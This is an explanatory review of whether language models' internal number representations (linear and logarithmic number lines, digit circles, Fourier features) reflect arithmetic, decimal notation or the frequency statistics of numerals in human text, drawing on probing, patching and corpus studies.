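# Whether language models' number representations mirror arithmetic or the statistics of text about numbers

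## What structures could a language model's number representations resemble?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a text. It represents each word and numeral as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of values that gives a point's position in a space with one dimension per value. Researchers have found that the points for different numbers form orderly patterns, such as circles and curves. A model's number geometry is the pattern of distances and directions among these points.

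Such patterns look like arithmetic, but they may not show that the model represents the number system, because a model that learns from text alone is trained on numbers only as numerals and number words. The numerals follow the rules of decimal notation, and people use some of them far more often than others, in prices, dates and clock times. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, point out that the same digits can stand for a number or serve as a mere string, as 911 does when it is an emergency telephone number. A model's number geometry could therefore resemble arithmetic, decimal notation, the statistics of text about numbers, or none of these.

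### How numerals become vectors

Before a model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For example, "statistical relationship" might become "stat", "istical" and "relationship" (Williams, 2025, *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*). Tokenizers treat numerals differently across model families. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen models and the early versions of Meta's Llama give every digit its own token, while newer Llama versions have a single token for each number of one, two or three digits. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) lists one token each for 99 and 100 in Llama-3, but two tokens for 99 and three for 100 in Qwen and Google's Gemma.

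A language model assigns each token in its vocabulary a vector, called an embedding. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write e(n) for the embedding of the number n and study the numbers from 0 to 999, each of which is a single token in Llama-3's vocabulary. A token's embedding is the same wherever the token occurs, so 911 starts with the same vector in a sum as in a list of telephone numbers. The model then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds an update to each token's vector, computed from that vector and the vectors of the tokens before it. The resulting vectors, called hidden states, can differ for 911 between the sum and the telephone list.

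From the last hidden state the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. Training consists mainly of next-token prediction: the model receives a stretch of text, its output goes up against the token that actually followed, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights to make that token more probable next time. Nothing in the procedure mentions quantities. After "12 + 30 =" it favours "42" because texts mostly continue that way. (Many models go through further training on human ratings, which can reward an answer for being true.)

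A thousand-dimensional vector can't be read by eye, so researchers use probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions that learn to predict a property from a model's internal vectors. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the idea to work of about 2015 that looked for grammatical properties in word vectors. For numbers, a common target is the residue n mod T, the remainder when n is divided by T. With T = 10, the residue is the last decimal digit, and the numbers from 0 to 999 fall into ten classes of a hundred each. Fu and colleagues train a probe to predict the class from e(n) and score it with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect. Correcting for guessing matters because random guesses are right half the time when T = 2 but only a tenth of the time when T = 10.

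A successful probe shows that the vectors contain information, but not that the model uses it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) warns that the probe may have picked up an incidental correlation. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers need to change the model's vectors or its training data and observe the effect. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes a widespread method called activation patching, in which the experimenter replaces some of the hidden states for one input with hidden states from another. If the prediction changes, the model depended on the replaced states.

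### Structural correspondence and content

"Resemblance" here means structural correspondence, a mapping between two sets under which relations in one set match relations in the other. For example, ten points spaced evenly around a circle can be paired, in clockwise order, with the digits 0 to 9. Each step clockwise then matches the change in a numeral's last digit when counting up by one, including the step from 9 back to 0. *Understanding Structural Representations* (Artiga, 2026) adopts a definition in which a function f maps the items of one set onto the items of the other, and a relation V holds between two items a and b exactly when a relation H holds between f(a) and f(b). In the example, V is "one step clockwise" and H is "next last digit".

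The pairing of points and digits is also an isomorphism, meaning that it is one-to-one and preserves structure in both directions. A geometric pattern that mirrors one structure completely may mirror another only in part. If we wind all the natural numbers around the same circle, 7, 17 and 27 land on the same point. Counting up still means moving one step clockwise, but the circle doesn't show that 27 is larger than 7.

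Two things can correspond in this way without sharing any physical property. O'Brien's example in *How Does Mind Matter?* is a thermostat in which a strip made of two metals bends with the temperature of the room and so switches the furnace. The strip's curvatures are ordered from less to more in the same way as the temperatures. An internal state's content is what it represents, rightly or wrongly. A strip that jams in the 20-degree position while the room cools to 15 misrepresents the temperature. On a theory that grounds content in structural correspondence, the strip represents temperature at least partly because the two orders match. Few theorists think this match is enough by itself, and most add that the system must use it in a way that explains the system's success at some task.

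Williams uses colour words to show how a match between a model's representations and the world can mislead. A model's vectors for colour words might mirror the similarities among colours, but the ways people use those words in text may mirror those similarities too. The model may rely only on the match with usage, and its match with the colours would then be a side effect. The same problem arises for numbers. If the model relies on a match with arithmetic, its number states are about numbers, and a state that leads to a wrong sum can misrepresent them. If it relies on a match with text statistics, the same states are about numerals and how people use them in text, and a wrong sum that writers often produce would count as a correct prediction.

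### Arithmetic, notation and text

Arithmetic structure consists of the natural numbers with their order, addition, multiplication and the successor relation, which leads from each number to the next. None of it depends on how the numbers are written, so thirteen is prime whether it is written as 13, XIII or 1101 in binary.

In arithmetic, the distance between two numbers can be measured by their difference or by their ratio. The difference between two numbers' logarithms depends only on their ratio, so on a logarithmic scale 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200. Logarithmic spacing crowds large numbers together, and psychologists use it because people tell large numbers apart less finely than small ones. Marjieh and colleagues use the distance 1 − exp(−|ln x − ln y|). For positive numbers, this equals 1 minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger, apart from the effect of a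 tiny constant they add to include zero.

Decimal notation is the base-10 place-value system, in which 357 stands for 3·100 + 5·10 + 7. It has features that the numbers themselves lack, such as last digits that repeat every ten numbers and numerals that grow longer at 10, 100 and 1,000. It also has its own measure of distance, the edit distance (or Levenshtein distance), which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another.

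Ten is special because of how we write numbers, which is easy to confuse with arithmetic because everyone learns arithmetic in base 10. In base 8, the last digit repeats every eight numbers, and one hundred is written as 144, which isn't round. The last decimal digit determines whether a number is divisible by 2 or by 5, since both divide ten, but not whether it is divisible by 3 or 7. In base 8, the last digit still determines divisibility by 2 but no longer by 5. Researchers have found repeating patterns in models with periods of 2, 5 and 10. A pattern that repeats every ten is consistent with arithmetic, since a number's remainder mod 10 is an arithmetical property. But numbers have remainders for every other divisor too, so arithmetic doesn't explain why ten should stand out over seven or thirteen, while base-10 notation does.

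Text statistics describe how often each numeral occurs in a particular body of writing, which is its frequency, and which other words and numerals it occurs near. Co-occurrence is how often two words appear near each other, usually compared with what would be expected by chance. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) starts from the probability P(i, j) that words i and j appear within the same short window of text, and from each word's overall probability, P(i) and P(j). The logarithm of P(i, j) / (P(i)·P(j)) is the pointwise mutual information of the two words. For example, if each word has a probability of one in a thousand, they would appear together by chance with a probability of one in a million. If the actual probability is four in a million, the ratio is 4 and its natural logarithm is about 1.4. A value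 of zero would mean that the words appear together exactly as often as expected by chance.

Fu and colleagues usefully divide co-occurrence further, into a numeral's associations with ordinary words and its associations with other numerals. Replacing every numeral in a corpus with one drawn at random, weighted by how common each numeral is, removes both kinds of association but leaves the frequencies roughly unchanged.

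Number representations could also resemble the structure of dates and clock times. Days of the month run to 31, hours to 12 or 24, and minutes to 59, so certain numerals often appear beside month names or after a colon. These limits come from calendars and clocks, not from arithmetic or place value. Karkada and colleagues distinguish the months of the year, which wrap around from December to January, from historical years, which form an open series like the number line.

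### Three pairs of numbers

The table compares the candidate structures using the numbers 99, 100, 101 and 900. The last column counts the edits between the same numbers written in base 8, as 143, 144, 145 and 1604.

| Pair | Plain difference | Difference of natural logarithms | Single-character edits | Edits in base 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 and 100 | 1 | about 0.01 | 3 | 1 |
| 100 and 101 | 1 | about 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
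| 100 and 900 | 800 | about 2.2 | 1 | 2 |

The numbers 100 and 101 are close in value, on either measure, and one edit apart as strings. Arithmetic and notation would therefore both lead one to expect a model's vectors for them to lie close together, so finding that they do favours neither. By value, 99 is as close to 100 as 101 is, but the strings "99" and "100" share no characters. The numbers 100 and 900 are eight hundred apart in value but only one edit apart as strings. A model that places 100 nearer to 900 than to 99 has a geometry that fits the strings rather than the quantities. Only observations like this, on which the candidates make different predictions, can be evidence for one against the other. The change of base alters the edit counts but neither measure of value.

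Few pairs of consecutive numbers can show whether a model's representations follow numerical value or written form. Nine in ten such pairs differ by a single digit, so they are close by both measures. The measures diverge only where a 9 turns over, as in 99 and 100. A model could thus score well on a test of neighbouring numbers whichever structure its vectors followed, so researchers have to choose their cases deliberately. Marjieh and colleagues did so by asking which of two test tubes, with concentrations of 685 and 791 parts per million, is closer to the 785 that someone needs. 791 is closer in value, with a gap of 6 rather than 100, but 685 is closer as a string, with an edit distance of 1 rather than 2. A model comparing quantities would therefore choose a different tube from one comparing strings.

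The table has no column for text statistics because they have to be measured in a corpus and can't be worked out from the numerals alone. The pair 100 and 900 might not distinguish text statistics from notation, since both numbers are round and writers may well use them in similar ways. A better pair is 31 and 32, which differ by one in value and by one digit in writing, but only 31 can be a day of the month.

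## What patterns does human writing about numbers contain?

In *Cross-Linguistic Regularities in the Frequency of Number Words*, Dehaene and Mehler (1992) examined number words in text from seven languages and found that people mostly use larger numbers less often. The exceptions are reference points such as 10, 12, 15, 20, 50 and 100, which are more common than the numbers around them.

In *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023) found about 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus, a collection of 100 million words of speech and writing from the late twentieth century. The number 1 occurs 302,676 times, 2 occurs 180,079 times and 3 occurs 98,035 times. The table gives their counts for three round numbers and the numbers on either side.

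| Round number | One below | The number itself | One above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 881 | 14,819 | 429 |
| 1,000 | 182 | 6,975 | 54 |
| 1,000,000 | 13 | 4,778 | 9 |

The number 100 appears in writing about 17 times as often as 99 and about 35 times as often as 101. Size can't explain these differences, because 99 and 101 are each only one away from 100.

In the written part of the corpus, the numbers 1 to 9 appear as words 66% of the time, while 10 to 999,999 appear as numerals 93% of the time. A language model has separate tokens for "3" and "three", so statistics for the numeral alone cover only part of what people write about the number.

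### How fast frequency falls

Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2025), in *The compositional nature of number concepts*, counted how often the numbers from 1 to 99 appear in Google's collection of digitised books in English, French, German, Italian, Russian and Spanish. Because "twenty" also occurs inside "twenty-one", they subtracted the counts of longer number words from those of the shorter words they contain. Log frequencies were very similar across languages, with a correlation of at least 0.97 between any two, and numerals followed nearly the same profile as words.

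In English, the frequency of a number n follows a power law, falling roughly as 1/n². A plot of log frequency against log n is roughly a straight line with a slope of −2.05.

Under a power law, the relative frequency of two numbers depends only on their ratio. For 5 and 50,

f(5) / f(50) = (50/5)^α = 10^α,

which is 100 when α = 2. The result is the same for 2 and 20. But 50 is a round number, and so more common than this calculation suggests. When Pajot and colleagues allowed for divisibility as well as size, the slope for English was −2.09, and the base-10 logarithm of frequency rose by 0.65 for multiples of 10, by 0.47 for multiples of 5 and by 0.12 for even numbers. Both 5 and 50 are multiples of 5, so that term cancels. The difference between their log frequencies is then 2.09 − 0.65 − 0.12 = 1.32, which makes 5 about 21 times as common as 50.

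Benford's law concerns the first digits of numbers. *Co-occurrence of the Benford-like and Zipf Laws Arising from the Texts* (2018) traces it to Simon Newcomb, who noticed in 1881 that the pages of logarithm tables wore unevenly, and to Frank Benford, who rediscovered it in 1938. The law gives the probability that a number begins with the digit d as

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d),

or about 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. It follows from a power law with α = 1. If frequency is proportional to 1/n, the stretch from d to d + 1 has a total frequency proportional to ln((d + 1)/d), and the stretch from 1 to 10 has a total proportional to ln 10. Dividing the first by the second gives Benford's formula. The stretches from 10 to 100 and from 100 to 1,000 give the same proportions.

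Numbers in text don't fit that assumption well. In *Frequency of occurrence of numbers in the World Wide Web*, Dorogovtsev, Mendes and Oliveira used Google in December 2004 to estimate how many web pages contained each number. They found an exponent of about 0.5 for powers of ten and 1.3 for numbers that don't end in zero. With an exponent of 2, as for number words, about 56% of numbers would begin with 1. Benford's law is therefore only a rough guide to numerals in text, but it shows how the first digit, a feature of the notation, can depend on the sizes of the numbers people write about.

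### Round numbers

People use some round numbers more than others. Woodin and colleagues tested a scheme in which a number has "10-ness" if it is a single digit times a power of ten, such as 30 or 400, and "2.5-ness" if it is one to nine times 25, 250 and so on, such as 75 or 750. After allowing for size, 10-ness raised frequency most, followed by 2.5-ness. Being a multiple of five alone, as 815 is, made almost no difference. A numeral's frequency thus rises and falls with a period of ten, with larger rises at numbers like 50 and 100.

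People use round numbers for approximate quantities. Pajot and colleagues compared the phrases "about n" and "exactly n". Relative to other numbers, multiples of five were about 1.5 times as frequent after "about" as after "exactly", while numbers one above or below a multiple of ten were more common after "exactly". In most of the languages studied, numbers such as 21 and 31 are rarer than 23 and 33, perhaps because people round 21 and 31 to 20 and 30.

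In all six languages, 24 is more common than 26, and 36 is more common than 34, which rounding doesn't explain. In English, the two more common numbers are built from the same four words as the two less common ones. The more common number in each pair has more small divisors, and across the whole range, numbers divisible by 2 or by 3 tend to be more common, though numbers divisible by 7 don't. How often people use a number is therefore related to its divisibility by 3, an arithmetical property that decimal notation doesn't display directly.

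### Years and clock times

Years are an exception to the general fall in frequency as numbers get larger. Dorogovtsev and colleagues found the number 2004 on about 3 billion of the 8 billion pages that Google then covered, compared with 154 million pages for 1000. Before 2004, frequency fell with distance from the present, roughly as 1/(2005 − n)^1.2, so among past years the larger number is usually more common. Woodin and colleagues found a similar peak in the British National Corpus, whose compilers finished collecting texts in 1994. The ten numbers whose frequency most exceeded that expected from their size and roundness were all between 1984 and 1993. The peak evidently depends on when the texts were written, not on arithmetic or place value.

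Clock times follow a different pattern. Kim, Pethe and Skiena (2020), in *What time is it?*, extracted references to the hour from 52,183 novels. In the novels from Project Gutenberg, an online library, they found 21,810 references to midnight and 21,646 to noon, far more than to any other hour. Writers usually name these two with words rather than numerals. Among references to other hours that were clearly a.m. or p.m., two o'clock occurs 1,998 times and ten o'clock 1,406 times, counting both halves of the day. So 2 is only 1.4 times as common as 10, whereas a 1/n² law would make it 25 times as common.

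Particular words also tend to appear near each hour of the day. Kim and colleagues looked for words that were unusually frequent within three sentences of each hour. "Breakfast" was most strongly associated with seven, eight and six o'clock, and "moon" with eleven at night, midnight and one in the morning. The numbers 11 and 1 differ by ten, but these two hours are only two hours apart across midnight. The researchers pooled the words for neighbouring hours, which makes neighbours look somewhat more alike than they are. Months have a similar cyclical structure, since how often two of them appear together depends on the interval between them. For minutes, 15 and 30 are round numbers because they are a quarter and a half of an hour.

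### Weber's law in word vectors

Frequencies describe each number separately. *The use of number words in natural language obeys Weber's law* (Rinaldi and Marelli, 2019) uses word vectors to test whether people also use neighbouring numbers in similar ways. Under Weber's law, the smallest difference people can perceive between two quantities grows in proportion to their size, so they are harder to tell apart as the ratio of the smaller to the larger approaches one.

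Rinaldi and Marelli took their vectors from a small neural network that learned to predict words from the two words on either side, in an English corpus of 2.8 billion words. Its training did not involve seeing or counting objects. They compared the vectors for all 171 pairs of number words from "two" to "twenty", leaving out "one" because it is often a pronoun. They measured the distance between two vectors as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so vectors pointing the same way have a distance of zero.

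The distance between two number words' vectors had a correlation of 0.76 with the difference between the numbers. Phrases such as "two or three" might have produced this effect, so the researchers counted how often each pair of words shared a sentence. The correlation was still 0.74 after they controlled for those counts. Number words can therefore have similar vectors because they fit into similar sentences, whether or not they appear together.

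To test for Weber's law, Rinaldi and Marelli tried to predict the ratio of the numbers in each pair from the distance between their vectors and the variance of the values within each vector. They took the variance as a sign of how loosely people use a word. Together, these measures accounted for 80% of the variation in the ratios. With the variances held fixed, the vectors were closer together when the ratio was closer to one. The researchers reported the same pattern in Dutch, German, Italian, French, Russian, Hindi, Chinese and Esperanto.

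The comparison of nine languages included Esperanto, invented in the nineteenth century, to test whether the pattern requires a long cultural history. The pattern appears in Esperanto too, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't require one, because nearly everyone who writes Esperanto grew up speaking another language. The comparison also can't separate the effects of numerical size and decimal counting, because all nine languages count mainly in tens.

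It is also unclear how much the vectors add to plain frequency. The logarithms of the two words' frequencies alone accounted for 77% of the variation in the ratios, and adding the vector measures raised this to 85%. The same measures accounted for only 25% of the variation for months, but a poor fit was to be expected because Rinaldi and Marelli numbered the months from 1 to 12, which puts December and January at opposite ends. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for their conclusion that Weber's law is special to numbers.

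In *Toward a unified account of nonsymbolic and symbolic representations of number*, Rinaldi, Parente and Marelli (2022) used language data to predict how well people compare two numbers. The language data predicted performance better than the true ratio of the two numbers when people compared number words, but the ratio was the better predictor when they compared arrays of dots. The way people use number words is therefore related to quantity but doesn't match it perfectly.

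### Why people write about numbers this way

Dehaene and Mehler considered sampling, notation, the environment and human psychology as explanations. Sampling distorts some counts. Numbers between about 36,000 and 40,000 are unusually common in the British National Corpus because some of its texts cite page numbers in a news archive. In the larger set of novels that Kim and colleagues used, scanning software often misread "I am" as "1 am", which inflated the count for one in the morning to 29,582. But such accidents can't produce the same fall in frequency in every language.

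Notation matters too, because multiples of ten below a hundred have shorter names than their neighbours. But the effects of size and divisibility barely changed when Pajot and colleagues controlled for word length.

Small numbers may be common in writing because people encounter small groups more often than large ones. Some larger numbers may also be common because of how objects fit together. Eggs, for example, come in boxes of 6 or 12, which pack neatly into rectangles. But people also choose how to package and measure things. As Woodin and colleagues note, a speaker can say "10 minutes" instead of "600 seconds", so small numbers are common partly by convention.

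Dehaene and Mehler concluded that psychology accounts for most of the data. In their view, people represent magnitudes on a compressed scale and use certain numbers as reference points. Pajot and colleagues propose more specifically that people mentally build numbers from 1 by addition and multiplication, and use a number less often the more work it takes to build. A model based on this idea, with three adjustable parameters, accounted for 83% of the variation in English log frequencies but did not reproduce the peaks at multiples of ten. Adding a fourth parameter, for rounding to the nearest ten, raised the figure to 96%. This fit is consistent with their account but doesn't rule out a role for the environment. Woodin and colleagues say they can't determine from their own counts why people favour small and round numbers.

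The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi has argued for an influence in the opposite direction, from how often people need numbers to how they represent them. A short calculation shows how a logarithmic number line could result. Suppose a mind places numbers on an internal line of fixed length, and noise blurs every position by the same amount. If the number n occupies a stretch of length s(n), the typical error in judging n is proportional to 1/s(n). If P(n) is the probability of needing n, the average error is proportional to the sum of P(n)/s(n) over all n, where the stretches must add up to the length of the line.

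In the best arrangement, moving a little length from one number to another brings no gain. This requires P(n)/s(n)² to be the same for every n, so s(n) is proportional to the square root of P(n), and a number needed 100 times as often gets ten times as much room. If P(n) falls as 1/n², s(n) falls as 1/n, and adding up the lengths gives a position that grows as ln n. If P(n) fell only as 1/n, the positions would grow as the square root of n. Even a 1/n² law would not give a logarithm if large errors counted disproportionately more, as they do when the error is squared.

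Pajot and colleagues object that this kind of account assumes the 1/n² law instead of explaining it. They add that people invented number words and could in principle use them with any frequencies they liked. This objection concerns why the words' frequencies are related to quantity. For a language model that learns from the text, the consequence is similar whether that relation comes from people's surroundings or from their minds.

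### Traces of quantity in text

Most numbers in text refer to quantities. In *Numbers in context*, Woodin and Winter examined 3,600 numbers and found that 83.4% stated a quantity, 11.8% gave a position in an order, and 4.8% served only as names, such as bus numbers. Word order also carries information about size. According to *Spatial structure in the cultural ecosystem of number*, the smaller number tends to come first in phrases such as "19 dogs and 32 cats".

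Text statistics and arithmetic are therefore not independent. In Pajot and colleagues' English data, the logarithm of a number accounts for 82% of the variation in the logarithm of its frequency, and vice versa. If a model's vectors encoded nothing about the numbers from 1 to 99 except how often people use them, a probe could still recover 82% of the variation in the numbers' logarithms, and the model would appear to have a compressed number line.

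If the vectors encoded only frequency, the probe's errors would fall mainly on round numbers. Based on the English figures for how size and divisibility affect frequency, 50 is about as common as a non-round number near 13 should be. Such vectors would therefore place 50 near 13 rather than between 49 and 51, where vectors that encoded value would place it.

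## What shapes have been found in models' number representations?

Researchers have reported straight number lines, compressed number lines, circles and groupings by shared digits, sometimes in the same model. These reports need not conflict, because a vector with thousands of dimensions can encode a number's size along one direction and its last digit along two others.

### Several shapes in one vector

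Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a number's vector as the sum of a straight line and several circles. A slightly more general version, which lets the line be compressed, is

v(n) ≈ m(n)·u + Σ [cos(2πn/T)·a_T + sin(2πn/T)·b_T], summed over T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Here m(n) is a magnitude term that rises smoothly with n, such as n itself or its logarithm. The directions u, a_T and b_T are the same for every number. Each cosine and sine is a Fourier feature, a component that rises and falls with a fixed period. The pair for a period T moves the point once around a circle every T numbers. When T = 2, the sine is always zero, which leaves two points, one for even numbers and one for odd.

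The table shows this for 49, 50 and 59, with m(n) = n. A number's position on a circle is the angle 360°·n/T, leaving out whole turns.

| Number | Magnitude | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 49 | 180° | 288° | 324° | 176.4° |
| 50 | 50 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 180° |
| 59 | 59 | 180° | 288° | 324° | 212.4° |

The numbers 49 and 59 end in the same digit, so they share a point on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. The numbers 49 and 50 are neighbours on the line and on the period-100 circle, but they are at opposite points on the period-2 circle.

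Whether 49 is closer to 50 or to 59 overall depends on the sizes of the components. Suppose all the directions are perpendicular and every circle has radius 1. Two points on a circle separated by an angle θ have a squared distance of 2 − 2 cos θ, and the squared distances for the components add up. Between 49 and 50, the circles contribute 4 + 1.38 + 0.38 + 0.004, or about 5.77. Between 49 and 59, they contribute only 0.38. If one step along the line has length w, the totals are 5.77 + w² and 0.38 + 100w², so 49 is closer to 59 when w is less than about 0.23. A probe for magnitude could still place 49 next to 50 because it can use only the direction u.

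Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for these components in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, using its hidden states for the numbers 0 to 360. A Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a series repeats at each period, showed peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. The researchers also included a period of 100, partly because the signal there was large and partly because people count in base 10, so the evidence for that period is less independent.

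In GPT-J's vectors for the numbers 0 to 99, position along the direction of greatest variation changed roughly linearly with the number's value. When the numbers up to 360 were included, the line broke sharply at 100. Decimal notation can explain the break, because numerals gain a third digit at 100 while quantity has no break there. A change in the number of tokens can't explain it, because GPT-J has a single token for each of these numbers.

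Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, measured the angles between such directions for the numbers 1 to 9 in Qwen2.5-Math, a model with extra training on mathematical text. The direction that separated odd from even numbers was nearly perpendicular to the direction for magnitude, at 88.8°. The direction that separated primes from composites was at only 68.8° to the direction for magnitude. We would expect this smaller angle from arithmetic. The odd and even numbers from 1 to 9 both average 5, but the primes average 4.25 and the composites 6.75, so separating primes from composites also partly separates small numbers from large ones.

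### Straight and compressed number lines

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave addition problems with numbers of two to ten digits to two LLaMA-2 models and Mistral-7B. They trained linear probes to recover the numbers from the models' hidden states. The probes' predictions correlated closely with the true values, though fewer than half came within 1% of them. Nonlinear probes did no better.

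Zhu and colleagues used probes that predicted log₂ x instead of x because the values covered such a wide range. They found a direction along which a number's logarithm rises steadily, which is a compressed number line, not the evenly spaced one the title suggests. "Linearly" in the title describes how the probe reads the vector.

They also shifted Mistral's hidden states along the direction a probe had learned for the answer. In the most effective layers, the model then gave a larger answer 73% of the time. Any larger answer counted as a success, so the experiment shows that the direction affects the size of the answer but gives little evidence about the spacing.

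AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, measured the spacing between numbers in six models. They chose groups of numbers around successive powers of ten, found the direction in which the hidden states varied most, and estimated the factor β by which the gap between groups grows from one power of ten to the next. Even spacing would give β = 10, logarithmic spacing would give β = 1, and stronger compression would give a value below 1. The estimates ranged from 0.54 for Pythia-2.8B to 1.33 for a small Llama-3.2 model, all much closer to logarithmic than to even spacing. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the numbers were barely in order along this direction, with a rank correlation of 0.41.

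β depends heavily on how the direction is chosen. When AlQuabeh and colleagues instead picked the direction that best matched the true values, β rose to between 1.15 and 14.87. Searching for a direction that matches n favours even spacing if any direction in the vectors allows it.

Numeral length also complicates the results, because each power of ten adds a digit, so length rises almost exactly with the logarithm of the number. AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the analysis with random letter strings of matching lengths. In GPT-2 Large, the letter strings showed almost no order, with a rank correlation of 0.11 compared with 0.95 for numbers. But in Mistral-7B and Pythia-2.8B, the letter strings reached 0.89, not far below the 0.96 and 0.94 for numbers. Much of the apparent number line in those two models could come from string length.

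A compressed number line, on which larger numbers sit closer together, is compatible with all three candidate structures (arithmetic, numeral length and frequency of use). Arithmetic includes ratios as well as differences, numerals get longer with the logarithm of the number, and people use larger numbers less often. An evenly spaced line would be more informative because it fits the differences between numbers better than it fits numeral length or frequency.

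### A preregistered test of logarithmic spacing

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) tested the two kinds of spacing against each other. Cacioli registered the hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. The main models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Cacioli put each of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five short sentences, averaged each number's hidden states across the sentences, and measured the distances between all 325 pairs of averages. Representational similarity analysis compares these distances with the ones a theory predicts.

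Differences between logarithms fitted better than plain differences in all 16 of the later layers of both models. In Llama's best layers, logarithmic differences explained 83–88% of the variance in the distances, compared with 14–32% for plain differences. Cacioli also fitted an exponent that would be 1 for even spacing and close to 0 for logarithmic spacing, and got about 0.01. Qwen-2.5-7B, which Cacioli added later, gave the same exponent but a weaker overall fit.

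When Cacioli separated the effect of a number's size from that of its numeral's length, the logarithm of the number explained 55–63% of the variance and the digit count only 8–15%, so numeral length didn't account for the result. Cacioli also tested 26 nouns to which the models assigned about the same probabilities as the 26 numbers. The distances between the nouns followed their meanings and hardly followed their frequencies. This makes frequency alone a less likely source of the number line, but other text statistics, such as which words numbers appear near, could still be the source.

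Cacioli attributes the compression to efficient coding, in which numbers that occur more often get more room, as in Piantadosi's account. In 500,000 web documents, the frequency of the integers up to 1,000 fell as 1/n^0.77. If each number gets room in proportion to its frequency, an exponent of exactly 1 produces a logarithmic line. With an exponent of 0.77, positions would grow as n^0.23, which is less compressed than Cacioli measured. The corpus result therefore supports compression better than the near-perfect logarithm. Cacioli also notes that the evidence is correlational, because the experiment did not change the training data.

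The apparent conflict between findings of logarithmic and even spacing mostly disappears because Zhu and colleagues' probes were already predicting logarithms. Cacioli reads Zhu and colleagues as having found even spacing, and reconciles the results by pointing out that a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over a short range. On a logarithmic line, the point halfway between 50 and 60 is about 54.8, which is hard to distinguish from the evenly spaced midpoint of 55, while the point halfway between 1 and 1,000 is about 32. That is correct, but it can't explain a good linear fit across numbers of two to ten digits.

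The straight line that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J is harder to reconcile with a logarithmic curve. Most of the numbers from 0 to 99 have two digits, and the curve bends less there than between 1 and 10. But the bend should still be visible, because the halfway point between 10 and 99 on a logarithmic line is about 31. The two studies used different models, layers and numbers, and any of these differences might be responsible.

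Cacioli's study is not evidence against Fourier features, because it didn't test for them. Cacioli planned to look for periodic patterns only if smooth curves fitted poorly, and they fitted well. A model could have large circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 and still fit a smooth curve well on the 26 numbers used: 1 to 10, 15, the multiples of ten from 20 to 100, and 150, 200, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000. Sixteen of these end in zero, so they all fall at the same point on each of those circles, and the circles add nothing to the distances for 120 of the 325 pairs. The digit count measures only the length of a numeral, so it doesn't capture the fact that 49 and 59 end in the same digit.

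Cacioli's list also has no non-round numbers above 15, which leaves too few to test whether the round ones are misplaced, as they would be if the vectors encoded only frequency.

Cacioli asked Llama and Mistral to compare quantities in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama's accuracy rose from 75% when the larger quantity was 1.05 times the smaller to 89% when it was three times the smaller. This dependence on ratio would be expected if the model represented numbers on a logarithmic line. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference between the quantities, although its geometry was just as logarithmic. Mistral also scored only 50% on a simple comparison of numerals, but this may be due to the wording of the question, since both models scored above 97% with the prompts from another of Cacioli's experiments.

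Both models also had logarithmic geometry for durations and distances, yet they performed at chance when comparing two durations or two distances. The questions mixed units such as minutes and hours, so the models may have failed at converting units rather than at comparing magnitudes. Cacioli planned a single-unit version but didn't run it.

The last experiment shifted hidden states along the direction for log magnitude while the models compared quantities. In Llama's layer 5, where the logarithmic geometry was modest, the shift changed the probability of the answer by 2.8 percentage points, about four times the effect of a shift in a random direction. In layer 23, where the geometry was strongest, it had only 1.2 times the effect of a random shift. The later layers might still use magnitude in a way that a shift along one straight direction doesn't affect. The direction is also uncertain,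 because with 4,096 dimensions and only 26 numbers, many directions fit the data perfectly.

### Circles for digits, waves for numbers

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained a separate probe for each digit of a number. Each probe maps a hidden state to a point on a circle on which the ten digits are evenly spaced. They trained the probes on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the remaining 200. They also tried writing the numbers in other bases.

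In base 10, the probes recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% of the time in Mistral 7B. In most other bases they succeeded no more than about 20% of the time, and a probe that mapped the whole number to one position on a circle succeeded less than 1% of the time. Llama's result is more striking because it has single tokens for numbers up to 999, whereas Mistral has a token for each digit and so might be expected to represent numbers digit by digit. The Llama probes also recovered up to 69% of the number words from "zero" to "fifty", although they had not been trained on any. The circles therefore do not depend on numbers being written in digits, though English number words are also decimal.

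To test whether Llama uses the circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts of the form "375 + 0 =" and reversed the part of the hidden state that lay along one digit's circle. This should move the digit halfway round the circle, so reversing the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The output was exactly as intended in 10–15% of cases and close to it in about half. A comparable change along a straight number line gave the intended output less than 1% of the time. The circles affect the output, but the model probably has other information about the number, since most outputs weren't exact. Levy and Geva also had to enlarge the reversed component 19-fold, which took the test well beyond the model's normal states.

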